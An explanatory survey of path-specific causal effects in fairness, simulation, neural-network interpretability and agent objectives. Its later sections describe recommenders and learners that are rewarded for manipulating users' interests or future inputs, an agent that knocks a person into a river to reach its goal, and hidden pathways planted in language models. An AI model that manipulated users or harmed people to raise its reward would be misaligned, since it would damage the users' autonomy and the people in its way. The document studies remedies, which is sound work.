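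The path-specific rule's score assumes that patients tolerate and take every drug as they would the reference drug, so even a reliable lead in that score would not mean that patients do better under the rule. In the value search, Nabi and colleagues divided the regimens into two groups and looked for the CD4 count below which patients should get the first group. The threshold was 550 for the path-specific rule and 250 for the ordinary one, so the two rules assign different groups of regimens to patients with counts in between. A clinic that can do nothing about side effects or missed doses should follow the ordinary rule, provided its estimates are sound. The path-specific rule is more useful to a clinic that could manage both.

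### Training a predictor under a constraint

In fairness research, the protected attribute takes the place of the action, and the decision takes the place of the reward. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as an effect of the attribute along forbidden paths, and leave the choice of paths to domain experts. For a construction job, an employer might permit the path from sex through a strength test but forbid the direct path and the path through the applicant's number of children. For an accounting job, the path through the strength test would also be unacceptable.

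They fit a statistical model to the data by choosing the parameters that

```
maximise    the likelihood of the data
subject to  ε_l ≤ estimated effect along forbidden paths ≤ ε_u
```

The result describes a hypothetical fair world that is as close as possible to the real one. But new applicants come from the real world, and their characteristics carry the forbidden effect. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore an applicant's actual value for any characteristic whose distribution the constraint may have changed, and average over the values it could take in the fair world. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) calls prediction for new people a key difficulty of the method. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) keeps the same definition of unfairness but treats training as the minimisation of a predictor's risk.

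Nabi and Shpitser tested the method by predicting reoffending from the COMPAS records of over 11,000 Florida defendants. They permitted the path from race through prior convictions and forbade the direct path. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Limiting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out of the model lowered accuracy further, to 64.0%.

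Another test used the Adult dataset, which records the incomes and characteristics of 48,842 people. The forbidden paths ran from sex to income directly and through marital status. In the unconstrained model, a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times higher if her sex had been set to male along these paths. Constraining the effect lowered accuracy from 82% to 72%. Dropping sex from the model did not lower accuracy, but it did not remove the forbidden effect either, because marital status still carried part of it.

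A constraint on a forbidden effect is only as reliable as the estimate of that effect. In a simulation, Nabi and Shpitser limited a direct effect to between −0.5 and 0.5 but estimated it with a wrong model of the outcome. The constraint appeared to be met during training, but a more robust estimator put the remaining effect at 3.07, about what it had been before. Engineers who pick whichever model predicts best therefore need an estimate of the forbidden effect that does not rely on that model.

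### Correcting each person's characteristics

Averaging over a characteristic discards the information it carries about the individual. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) correct the characteristic instead. If belonging to a group lowers a score by 10 points along a forbidden path, their method treats a member who scored 55 as having scored 65, recomputes everything that depends on the score, and then makes the prediction. Each person keeps their own noise term, so someone who did unusually well for their group still gets credit for it.

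This correction is exact if the model is right, for instance if the group effect is the same 10 points for everyone. If the model misses part of the effect, that part ends up in the noise term and the correction doesn't remove it. Chiappa and Gillam therefore give each corrected characteristic a hidden variable, and penalise the model if the hidden variable's distribution differs between the groups. The penalty makes the groups look alike on average, but it can't guarantee that the model's counterfactual is right for each person, because different models can give the same distributions.

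| Data | Forbidden influence | Method | Accuracy without restriction | Accuracy with restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race, directly | Constraint | 67.8% | 66.4% |
| Adult | Sex, directly and through marital status | Constraint | 82% | 72% |
| Adult | Sex, directly and through marital status | Correction | 83% | 79% to 82% |
| Berkeley admissions, altered | Sex, directly | Correction | 71.6% | 67.1% |
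| German Credit | Sex, directly and through savings, checking account and housing | Correction | 76% | 76% |

The two results for Adult suggest that correction preserves much more information than constraining the model does. With still longer training, the corrected predictor's accuracy fell to 74%, which Chiappa and Gillam equate with a dummy classifier's. By that standard, the constrained model, at 72%, had learned almost nothing useful. On German Credit, the restriction produced no measured loss of accuracy, but the test set of 300 people was too small to reveal a loss of a point or two.

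Lower accuracy is not necessarily a fault, because the recorded outcomes contain the forbidden effect. In the original Berkeley records of 4,526 applicants, for example, the university admitted 45.5% of men and 30.4% of women, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam added direct discrimination against women to the data. A predictor that used only the choice of department was right 67.9% of the time, so the corrected predictor's 67.1% is close to the best a fair one could do.

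### When the data leave the effect undetermined

All these methods need the forbidden effect to be identifiable, meaning that the data can determine it. If a recanting witness or a hidden cause prevents this, some researchers delete arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable. Nabi and Shpitser object that this amounts to "redefining success", since a repair in a false model gives no assurance about the real world. They suggest measuring the hidden cause, using bounds on the effect, or constraining a larger set of paths whose combined effect is identifiable. Constraining the larger set limits discrimination only if the effects along the added paths do not cancel the forbidden one.

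In *PC-Fairness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) calculate such bounds by sorting people into types according to how each variable would respond to every combination of its causes. The four types of reader in the proof by Avin and colleagues are an example. A linear programme then finds the smallest and largest effects possible under any shares of types that reproduce the data. If a designer tolerates effects of up to 0.1 in either direction, the verdict is that the predictor complies, that it violates the limit, or that the data do not determine which.

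In a synthetic dataset with a recanting witness but no hidden causes, the true effect was 0.179. The bounds were 0.177 and 0.184, so the researchers found a violation. An earlier method gave bounds of −0.26 and 0.27, which were too wide to show whether there was a violation. In a second dataset, a hidden cause affected the variables, and the researchers bounded the effect for four groups of people with particular characteristics. For one group, the true effect was 0.15 and the bounds were −0.45 and 0.55. The bounds for all four groups had a width of exactly 1, so the data gave no information about the decisions these people would have received in the altered condition.

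Wu and colleagues also calculated bounds on the total effect of sex for eight groups in the Adult data. Four groups violate the same limit of 0.1, one complies and three remain undecided. The number of response types grows very fast, from 16 for a yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no causes to more than four billion for one with five. If a witness is the only obstacle, the programme needs response types only for the witness. Wu and colleagues used the bounds to detect unfairness and left training predictors on them to future work.

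### A small admissions example

A college has 100 places and 200 applicants, 100 each from group 0 and group 1. Group 1 has had fewer educational opportunities. Opportunities affect applicants' preparation and, separately, their admissions test scores, for instance through coaching. The college sees only each applicant's group and whether their score is high or low. Group 0 has 60 high scorers and group 1 has 40. Of those admitted, 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers will graduate.

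The college permits group membership to affect admission through preparation, but forbids the direct path and the path through coaching. This makes opportunity a recanting witness, because preparation must reflect the applicant's actual opportunities while test performance must reflect those of the other group. Suppose that a third of group 1's low scorers would have scored high with group 0's coaching, and that better coaching never lowers a score.

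If the restriction has to hold for applicants with each combination of group and score, the college has to admit applicants by lottery. High scorers in group 1 would still score high with group 0's coaching, so they must have the same chance of admission as high scorers in group 0. By the same reasoning, low scorers must have the same chance in both groups. But a third of group 1's low scorers would have scored high with group 0's coaching, and that coaching must not raise the low scorers' average chance either. High and low scorers must therefore have equal chances. The college could never measure the share that is one third here, but any share above zero leads to the same policy.

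| Policy | Admitted from group 1 | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| All high scorers | 40 | 80 |
| Lottery | 50 | 60 |
| Best 50 from each group | 50 | 76 |
| Best 45 from group 0, best 55 from group 1 | 55 | 74 |

The last policy admits more people from the disadvantaged group and produces more graduates than the lottery does, so anyone who values both outcomes will prefer it.

### The dominance theorem

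Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that this is the usual situation. A policy is strongly Pareto-dominated if another policy within the same budget is better in the eyes of every stakeholder. For almost every distribution of applicants, every policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto-dominated. The main assumptions are:

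- Stakeholders agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on whether admitting a given applicant is worthwhile. They may disagree about how much diversity matters.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so large numbers of applicants are not tied.
- The restriction applies separately to at least two categories of applicants, such as age bands, and each category includes people from every group.

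The proof begins with the fact that an undominated policy must admit everyone above some cutoff in each group. The fairness requirement for one category ties the groups' cutoffs together, and the budget then fixes them, which leaves at most one candidate policy. That policy must also satisfy the requirement for a second category, which it could do only by a coincidence that a slight change in the distribution of applicants would undo.

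The theorem depends on the third assumption. If the college in the example required only that the *average* admission rate stay the same when the forbidden paths change, it could admit the best 50 from each group, and no other policy would dominate that one. The theorem also does not establish how large the loss is. "Almost every" refers to how rare the exceptions are, so a dominated policy may be only slightly worse than the policy that dominates it.

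A second theorem covers restrictions that apply to every combination of observed characteristics, as in the lottery. If changing the attribute along the forbidden paths could change the characteristics it affects to any other values, the decision can depend only on characteristics it does not affect. A college that also knew applicants' ages could admit them by age but not by test score. If the attribute shifts everyone's score by the same amount, however, the college can use score cutoffs that differ by that amount.

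Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate both theorems with 100,000 simulated applicants. In their example, the college may consider race directly, as in affirmative action, and only the path through the test is forbidden. They conclude that the college must admit every applicant with the same probability. But their derivation also changes the race that the committee sees. If the committee still sees each applicant's actual race, as their definition of the forbidden path implies, the probability of admission must be equal within each race but may differ between races. The policy is still dominated, because admitting the best scorers within each race would keep the same diversity and produce more graduates.

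### Replies to the theorem

One possible reply is that the theorem covers only preferences about who is admitted. People who think it wrong in itself to let race influence a decision through coaching do not have preferences of this kind, and they would accept fewer graduates to uphold that principle. They would still want to know how many fewer. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, split the loss of accuracy into a part for each path that a designer blocks, and compare it with the reduction in the gap between groups. This could matter in court, because some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a loss of accuracy as a justification for practices that disadvantage a group.

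Their experiments on real data almost always found a conflict between fairness and accuracy. Some earlier studies had found little or no conflict, but they often used fairness criteria that a perfect predictor satisfies automatically. A perfect predictor can still violate a restriction on pathways, because it reproduces any past discrimination that affected the outcomes.

Other researchers respond by changing the definition of fairness. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts that path-specific fairness rules out the best policies, and proposes a measure that many Pareto-optimal policies satisfy. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) adds that causal definitions often favour intuitively unfair policies even when the attribute has no causal effect on the decision. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026)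 proves which decision rules are optimal for any degree of fairness. It measures fairness by the effect of decisions on each group's average welfare, so it does not overturn the result about causal paths.

Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend dropping the constraint and including diversity in the utility function. That is reasonable for a college that can say how much it values diversity, but much less helpful for a news site that cannot write a defensible reward for readers' opinions.

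### Whether race or sex can be a cause

All of these methods treat a protected attribute as something that could have been different while the rest of the model stayed the same. Critics cite the statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation". Nilforoshan and colleagues note that an analyst who treats race as a cause has to specify what changing a person's race would mean. It could mean a different skin colour, different parents or a different neighbourhood, and each would affect schooling differently.

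One answer is to study the race that a decision-maker perceives. Researchers can change the name on a job application, or hide a person's appearance, and observe the decision. This makes the direct path well defined and testable. It does not help with the path through educational opportunities, since changing the name does not change the applicant's schooling.

Nabi and Shpitser argue that sex is assigned at random at conception, so no earlier cause confounds its effects. Race is not randomly assigned in this way, because it is associated with where a child's family lives and how much money the family has. Plečko and Bareinboim handle this by separately measuring a "spurious" effect, which comes from characteristics that are associated with the attribute but not caused by it. The analyst must still decide whether to treat neighbourhood as one of these characteristics or as a consequence of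 race, and that decision can change which disparities count as discrimination.

The objection is weak when applied to a recommender's own action, because the site can choose and randomise that action. It resembles the difficulty of separating a reader's preferences from their beliefs, where the doubt is about the variable the designer wants to protect.

### From single decisions to repeated ones

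The fairness methods restrict what may influence a decision, while a path-specific objective for an agent restricts which consequences of the decision count toward its reward. A lender's model could satisfy every restriction on the influence of race and still earn reward by steering customers into debt. Path-specific fairness therefore does not guarantee that an agent has no incentive to influence a delicate state.

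The estimation problems carry over to agents, and repeated action makes them worse. An agent's actions change the people it deals with next, so an effect estimated from last month's users may be wrong for this month's. The datasets in these studies do not contain such feedback. In the Adult records, for example, the predictions did not affect anyone's income.

The HIV study comes closest to an agent that acts repeatedly, but it covered only two decisions, and nobody treated patients according to the learned rules. Even with two decisions, its estimates were implausible. Each further decision lengthens the history the model must account for and leaves fewer patients who share any given history.

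## Simulators and neural networks, whose mechanisms can be rerun

Researchers can observe a real person under only one action at a time, but a program can run the same simulated person under two. It can so calculate a path-specific effect from its definition by running the model under the default action a′, running it again under the new action a with the same noise, and averaging the results over many simulated people. In the recommender example, reading is still a recanting witness, but this doesn't prevent the calculation, because the program computes both W(a) and W(a′) for the same reader. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe path-specific objectives as identifiable in simulation, even though experiments on the real environment cannot identify them.

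### Keeping the noise the same

Programmers usually try to reuse the noise by starting both runs from the same seed, the number that initializes a random number generator. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, show why this often fails. Their example simulates infections in two people who cannot infect each other. Whenever the program needs a random number, it takes the next one from a fixed sequence. Without a vaccine, person 1 falls ill, so the program uses one number for that infection, a second for the incubation period and a third to decide whether person 2 falls ill. If person 1 gets a vaccine and stays healthy, the program doesn't need an incubation period, so it uses the second number for person 2 instead. Person 2 may then fall ill in one run and not in the other, although person 1's vaccine has no effect on them.

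The averages within each scenario are still correct. Only comparisons of the same individual across scenarios are wrong, but a path-specific effect depends on those comparisons. One test is to add a placebo vaccine that draws random numbers and has no other effect. If any outcome changes, the program is not reusing the noise properly.

Buffalo and colleagues address this by calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection of person 2". The programmer must then decide which events count as the same in both runs. Suppose a patient sees one health worker in the first run and a different one at the same hour in the second. The random number stays the same if its label names the appointment, but changes if the label names the two people. Buffalo and colleagues stress that this choice is a modelling assumption, which no software can make automatically.

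In the recommender example, this decision can determine which article wins. Two thirds of users read the default article and one third read the new one. A programmer could reproduce those rates in at least three ways, using random numbers between 0 and 1:

| Rule for reading | Share who would read both | Score of the new article |
|---|---|---|
| One number per visit: read the new article if it is below 1/3, the default if it is below 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
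| A separate number for each article | 2/9 | 8/9 |
| One number per visit: read the new article if it is below 1/3, the default if it is above 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

All three programs match the results of every possible experiment on the readers. The top and bottom rows are the two populations from the proof by Avin and colleagues. A crossword with a click rate of 0.9 beats the new article under the first two rules and loses to it under the third.

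### Simulators that fit the same trial

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives a medical example of the same problem. In an imaginary trial, health depends on the dose of a drug. Average health is 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6, and at each dose individual results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Alice received dose 4 and scored 5, which is 2.8 below average. Three structural causal models fit the trial perfectly but disagree about how she would have done at dose 6:

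- If people keep their rank, she would again have been 2.8 below average, with a score of 6.9.
- If the ranks are reversed, she would have been 2.8 above average, with a score of 12.6.
- If her results at the two doses have a correlation of 0.61, her score is uncertain, with an average of 8.0.

De Lara proposes a procedure called normalisation, which separates what the trial can test from what it cannot:

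1. For each dose, find the increasing function that turns a standard bell curve into the distribution of results that the trial found.
2. Choose how one person's positions on the standard curve are related across doses.
3. Apply the functions from step 1 to those positions to get each person's results.

More trial data could show that the functions in step 1 are wrong, but a trial that gives each person one dose can't test the assumption in step 2. An analyst can therefore change that assumption and recalculate without refitting anything. In an ordinary simulator, the same equations contain both the functions and the assumption. Anyone who writes health as an average for the dose plus a noise term has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that people keep their rank. Changing the average in that equation changes the model's predictions about the trial but not the assumption about ranks.

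Normalisation makes it easy to report a score under several assumptions, but it does not show which assumption is right. Restricting the form of the model can resolve this, though the restrictions are also assumptions. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, all models that fit the data give the same counterfactuals if each noise value corresponds to exactly one outcome.

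The range of possible answers grows when an agent acts repeatedly. In a Markov decision process, one draw of the noise determines the next state for every combination of state and action. Even three states and two actions give 3⁶ = 729 such response patterns, and many ways of distributing probability among them fit the same data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) reports that bounds allowing for all of these distributions tend to be loose, and are sometimes just 0 and 1. The uncertainty also compounds from one step to the next.

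Lally and colleagues narrow the bounds with two assumptions. The first is that changing the action can change the outcome only if it makes some other outcome relatively more likely. The second is that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual. Their method also allows for transition probabilities estimated from limited data. It can then search for the fewest changes to an agent's past actions that would have led to a better result under every remaining model. These guarantees depend on the two assumptions, which the data cannot confirm.

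Many researchers instead pick one model, usually the Gumbel-max model, which adds a random number to the log-probability of each outcome and selects the outcome with the highest total. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) acknowledges that data alone cannot distinguish this mechanism from others with the same probabilities. The Gumbel-max model can also give odd answers. In a three-state example from *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), seeing a system move to state 1 raises the counterfactual probability of state 2 and lowers that of state 0, although the observation seems to give no information about either.

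How much this matters depends on what the simulator represents. If an agent will only act inside a computer game, the game's code determines the counterfactuals, so rerunning the code gives the right answer. If the simulator stands for human readers, the result partly reflects a choice the programmer made.

Language models are an intermediate case because the software that picks each word is known, but its details may not matter to anyone. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) ran Llama 3 8B-Instruct with two sampling methods that don't differ in the probability they give each word. When the researchers changed part of a text and replayed the random noise used in sampling, one method produced continuations closer to the original than the other. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) replayed the noise after altering a model's internal activity,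 and found that common ways of altering it have considerable unintended effects on the text.

### The barging task

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two simulations. In the simpler one, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person stands on the shorter path beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
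|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. The path-specific objective scores each plan as if the person stayed where they are now. Under that assumption, barging doesn't unblock the short path, so the agent takes the long path.

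The researchers also tested an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes barges by accident, and then takes the short path because the person is already in the river. To compare the agents, they calculated a corrected return with a penalty of 11 for barging, which none of the agents saw in training:

| Agent | Actual return | Path-specific return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|
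| Ordinary | 10 | Not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific with random errors | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The accidents raise the third agent's actual return to 1.43 but do not raise its score under the objective, so training does not encourage more of them. An agent that always took the long path after an accident would have a lower corrected return, because it would incur the penalty and then forgo the 10.

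This task illustrates the mechanism but does not show that anyone needs it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a designer who can write down a penalty of 11 could include it in the reward instead.

### The recommender task

The larger simulation adapts an environment from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. It has 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 parallel environments. Each recommender is a neural network with a single layer of 100 units. At every step, the program does the following:

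1. It samples users, choosing loyal types more often.
2. The recommender picks an article type for each user.
3. The user clicks with a probability equal to their interest in that type, and the recommender gets a reward of 1 for a click.
4. Users who click become more loyal, and users become more interested in whatever they were shown.

Interests are the delicate state, while the recommender may build loyalty freely. Loyalty is again a recanting witness.

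A recommender that learns only from the current click gains nothing by changing its future users. The incentive to change them comes from population-based training, which here compares the recommenders every 10 steps and replaces the worst with copies of the best. Recommenders whose users have become more predictable get more clicks, so they are copied more often. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden when a learning algorithm does not act on it, and they worry that a routine change to the training method can reveal it.

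Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the score that decides which recommenders to copy. They tried all three ways of filling in the users' interests. The fixed state used their initial interests, the policy baseline used uniformly random recommendations, and the state baseline made each user's favourite type slightly more attractive at every step.

Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. None meaningfully reduced recommendation accuracy or changed how loyalty developed, and each added less than 15% to training time.

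Interests still drifted under every method, and drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, because the environment makes users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one because it keeps showing users the same kind of article. Interests here are therefore not stable, and removing the incentive does not protect them.

A recommender can influence its users' interests even if its model treats those interests as fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that two standard methods, matrix factorisation and contextual bandits, assume that preferences never change, and studies how such systems still influence their users.

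The experiment shows that the objective can weaken one source of drift with little loss when the simulator contains the users' true interests and the exact rule for how those interests change. A real site would have to estimate both. Farquhar and colleagues calculated a corrected return for barging but could not do so here, because they did not know which changes in users' interests would be desirable.

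### Context-swapping

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, context-swapping, which moves each learner to a new copy of the environment at every step. With 20 learners and 20 copies, learner 3 might spend one step in copy 4, the next in copy 5, and so on. If the training method compares learners every 10 steps, no learner returns to a copy before the comparison, so a learner that changes the users in one copy benefits the competing learners that use that copy next.

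They tested the idea on two small problems. In one, a learner predicts two random quantities that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The wrong prediction adds 0.25 to the average squared error now and reduces it later. Ordinary training produced the correct predictions, while population-based training often led to the manipulative prediction. In the other problem, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. It is supposed to optimize only the current round, which means defecting, but some training methods taught it to cooperate to improve later rounds. Context-swapping largely removed both failures.

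Krueger and colleagues reported that context-swapping did not work well in the recommender environment. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison, it seemed effective at first, because constantly changing environments slowed learning. But the variety also acted as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting the peculiarities of one dataset. The recommenders eventually became more accurate, and users' interests drifted further than they did without context-swapping.

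Farquhar and colleagues interpret context-swapping as a crude policy baseline, in which the other copies supply the imputed interests. Learners eventually return to copies they have influenced, so context-swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. The copies also diverge over time, whereas a proper policy baseline starts again from the users' actual interests at each decision.

### Patching a path through a network

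Researchers can rerun a neural network's mechanism itself instead of a model of it. The network's internal calculations are usually deterministic given the input, so running it on two inputs gives the value of every internal variable under each. Path patching uses these values to compute the effect of a new input along chosen paths, while the other paths receive a default input.

Take a small network in which each layer adds its result to whatever it received. The first layer doubles the input x, and the second squares its own input:

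```
A = x + 2x
Y = A + A²
```

With a default input of 1, A is 3 and the output is 12. Four paths lead from the input to the output, and a researcher can send the new input, 2, along one of them at a time:

| Path carrying the new input | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither layer | 2 + 2 + (1 + 2)² = 13 | 1 |
| First layer only | 1 + 4 + (1 + 2)² = 14 | 2 |
| Second layer only | 1 + 2 + (2 + 2)² = 19 | 7 |
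| First layer, then second | 1 + 2 + (1 + 4)² = 28 | 16 |
| All four paths | 2 + 4 + (2 + 4)² = 42 | 30 |

In the fourth row, the first layer's result is a recanting witness. The researcher sets it to 4 where it enters the second layer and to 2 where it goes straight to the output. The four separate effects add up to 26, which is 4 short of the total because of an interaction inside the square.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) generalise this in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* by giving every path its own copy of the input, and note that the result equals Pearl's path-specific effect. They use it to test claims about which paths matter. If a claim is right, feeding a different input to all the supposedly unimportant paths should leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

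They applied the test to a standard explanation of how language models repeat earlier text. For example, if a passage mentions "Nathan" and another "N" appears later, the model predicts "athan". The explanation involves two attention heads, components that move information between tokens (words or pieces of words). The first head records which token came before each one, and the second uses those records to find the earlier "N" and copy what followed it.

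In a two-layer network, the paths named in this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the effect. Adding paths in which first-layer heads process the current token raised the figure to 48.6%. Inspecting these heads alone might not have revealed how much of their behavior the simple explanation left out.

A path effect in a network still depends on the choice of default. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list several options, including another input from the dataset, an average input and zero, and each defines a different experiment.

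### What patching one site leaves open

Most patching experiments replace the output of one component, or site, and recompute everything after it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) works out which explanations these experiments cannot distinguish.

Suppose site A feeds site B, their values are a and b, and in normal operation b = a. Both start at 0. Two possible mechanisms for the output are

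```
Y = a + b
Y = a + b + a·(b − a)
```

Setting a to 1 makes b equal 1 as well, and both mechanisms give 2. Setting only b to 1 gives 1 in both cases. The extra term is zero whenever researchers patch one site at a time. But if they set a to 1 and hold b at 0, the first mechanism gives 1 and the second gives 0. The direct effect of A is therefore 1 under the first mechanism and 0 under the second, although its total effect is the same under both.

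Kadu and colleagues calculate how common such ambiguities are when the connections between sites are linear and the possible mechanisms are polynomials of degree three or lower. For two sites, these polynomials have 10 independent coefficients, and patching one site at a time leaves 3 combinations of them undetermined, or 30.0%. For five sites, it leaves 40 out of 56 undetermined, or 71.4%. With a normalisation step between the sites, only terms of degree five or higher can stay hidden. With a softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, no polynomial term can stay hidden.

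Results from real networks are less clear-cut. In 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single-site patching always gave some evidence of a difference between mechanisms in this class, but the evidence was often much weaker than from patching both sites together. In 171 of the runs, the interaction most likely to stay hidden was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both sites were patched.

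They then measured an interaction directly in a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences in which, for instance, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to somebody. "S-Inhibition" heads reduce attention to the repeated name, and "Name Mover" heads copy the other one. If Y(u, v) is the output when the two heads have replacement values u and v, and 0 stands for a head's original value, the interaction is

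```
Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)
```

This interaction is zero if the Name Mover's effect stays the same when the S-Inhibition head changes. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size. Individual cases could change more, and the largest change in each run had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both its criteria for a small interaction in all 8 sentence templates. The planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too close to the limits of numerical precision.

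Adding up separate effects works well for this circuit. But the experiment fixed the Name Mover's output, so it does not show how the S-Inhibition head changes what the Name Mover writes. The researchers also could not have predicted the small interaction from single-site data. A cubic model fitted to such data had a median error of 7.45 on the network's scale of word scores, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

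### States the network never reaches

Patching several sites or different paths can put a network into a state that no input would produce. In the two-layer example above, A is always three times the input. If all inputs are whole numbers, the second layer never normally receives a 5, but the last single-path calculation gives it a 5.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1. If a researcher combines the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the top point, the result is √2 from the centre, outside the circle. With enough such combinations, some points will fall outside almost any shape other than a rectangular box aligned with the axes.

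Some of these departures are harmless because later layers do not respond to them. Others activate hidden pathways that the network does not use on real inputs, so the experiment may produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by penalising them while searching for which internal directions to patch, and they describe this as a first step.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how well researchers can detect the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts but could become active when somebody patched the network. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could see which of 1.4 million interventions had depended on them.

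On a task about pronouns, two common measures of the distance between patched and natural states did worse than chance as warning signs, because interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states. Liu and Chen's test forces later parts of the network back into their normal range and checks whether the answer stays the same. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 1 when individual units had left their normal range. When only the combination of values was abnormal, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version did better in some of these cases, but no version was reliable in all of them.

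Automated searches for effective interventions made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen ran one on the pronoun task in models with detectable planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes showed signs of this. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when the search excluded the directions known to carry the real signal.

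We may learn little about how the system normally works by measuring it under a condition that never occurs, like that of the reader who has learned about the polluted river but still has their old preferences.

### Training a causal structure into a network

Instead of discovering which paths a network uses, researchers can try to impose them. In interchange intervention training, introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, the designer writes a causal model of the task and assigns each of its variables to a group of neurons. Each training step then works as follows:

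1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. Rerun it on the base, but give the chosen neurons the values they had on the source.
3. Make the same swap in the causal model and note its output.
4. Adjust the network so that its output matches the causal model's.

If the error reaches zero for every pair of inputs, swapping a variable has the same effect in the network as in the causal model.

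Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only when both its inputs are true. It has two internal units, one for each input:

```
unit 1 = 0.45·x₁ + 0.05·x₂
unit 2 = 0.05·x₁ + 0.50·x₂
answer "true" if unit 1 + unit 2 > 1
```

When both inputs are true, the sum is 1.05, and otherwise it is at most 0.55, so the network is right on every input. But suppose unit 1 takes its value from the input (true, false) and unit 2 from (false, true). The causal model's output is "true", since each unit should represent a true input, but the network's sum is only 0.95. The network is wrong on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, and a single training step corrects all of them without changing its ordinary answers. No input could produce the combination of unit values in this example, so the method trains the network's behaviour in states it would never otherwise reach.

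Geiger and colleagues also tested larger networks. In one task, the network sees four handwritten digits, and the first determines which of the other three to report. The training data left out certain digits in certain positions. On test images that included these cases, ordinary training got none right and interchange training got 93.9%. Adding artificially rearranged images to ordinary training did nearly as well, at 90.9%. In a language task, however, adding similar artificial examples produced excellent answers but left the network with a very different internal structure from the causal model, and only interchange training produced both excellent answers and a similar structure. In a navigation task that required moving in a new combination of directions, interchange training by itself got 0.26% right.

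The result also depends on which neurons the designer assigns to which variable. In the digit task, assigning variables to later layers was ineffective, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that different assignments can give different results. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher has to supply the causal structure.

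The recommender's designer could use this method to train a click predictor with separate internal variables for reading and opinions, then hold the opinion variable at its default value when scoring an article. That would address part of Armstrong and Gorman's worry that a model may attribute the effects of one variable to another. But the causal model supplies the correct answers for the swapped cases, so the designer would already have to know what a reader would click on if they had read the new article but kept their old opinions.

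## Language models trained with a pathway cut out of the reward

A designer can decide which events count towards an agent's reward without knowing what readers would click on if they still held their old opinions. If the training signal cannot travel along a path, the agent gains nothing by using that path, and nobody has to know how large its effect would have been. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies this idea to language models. Sebastian Farquhar was also the first author of the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives.

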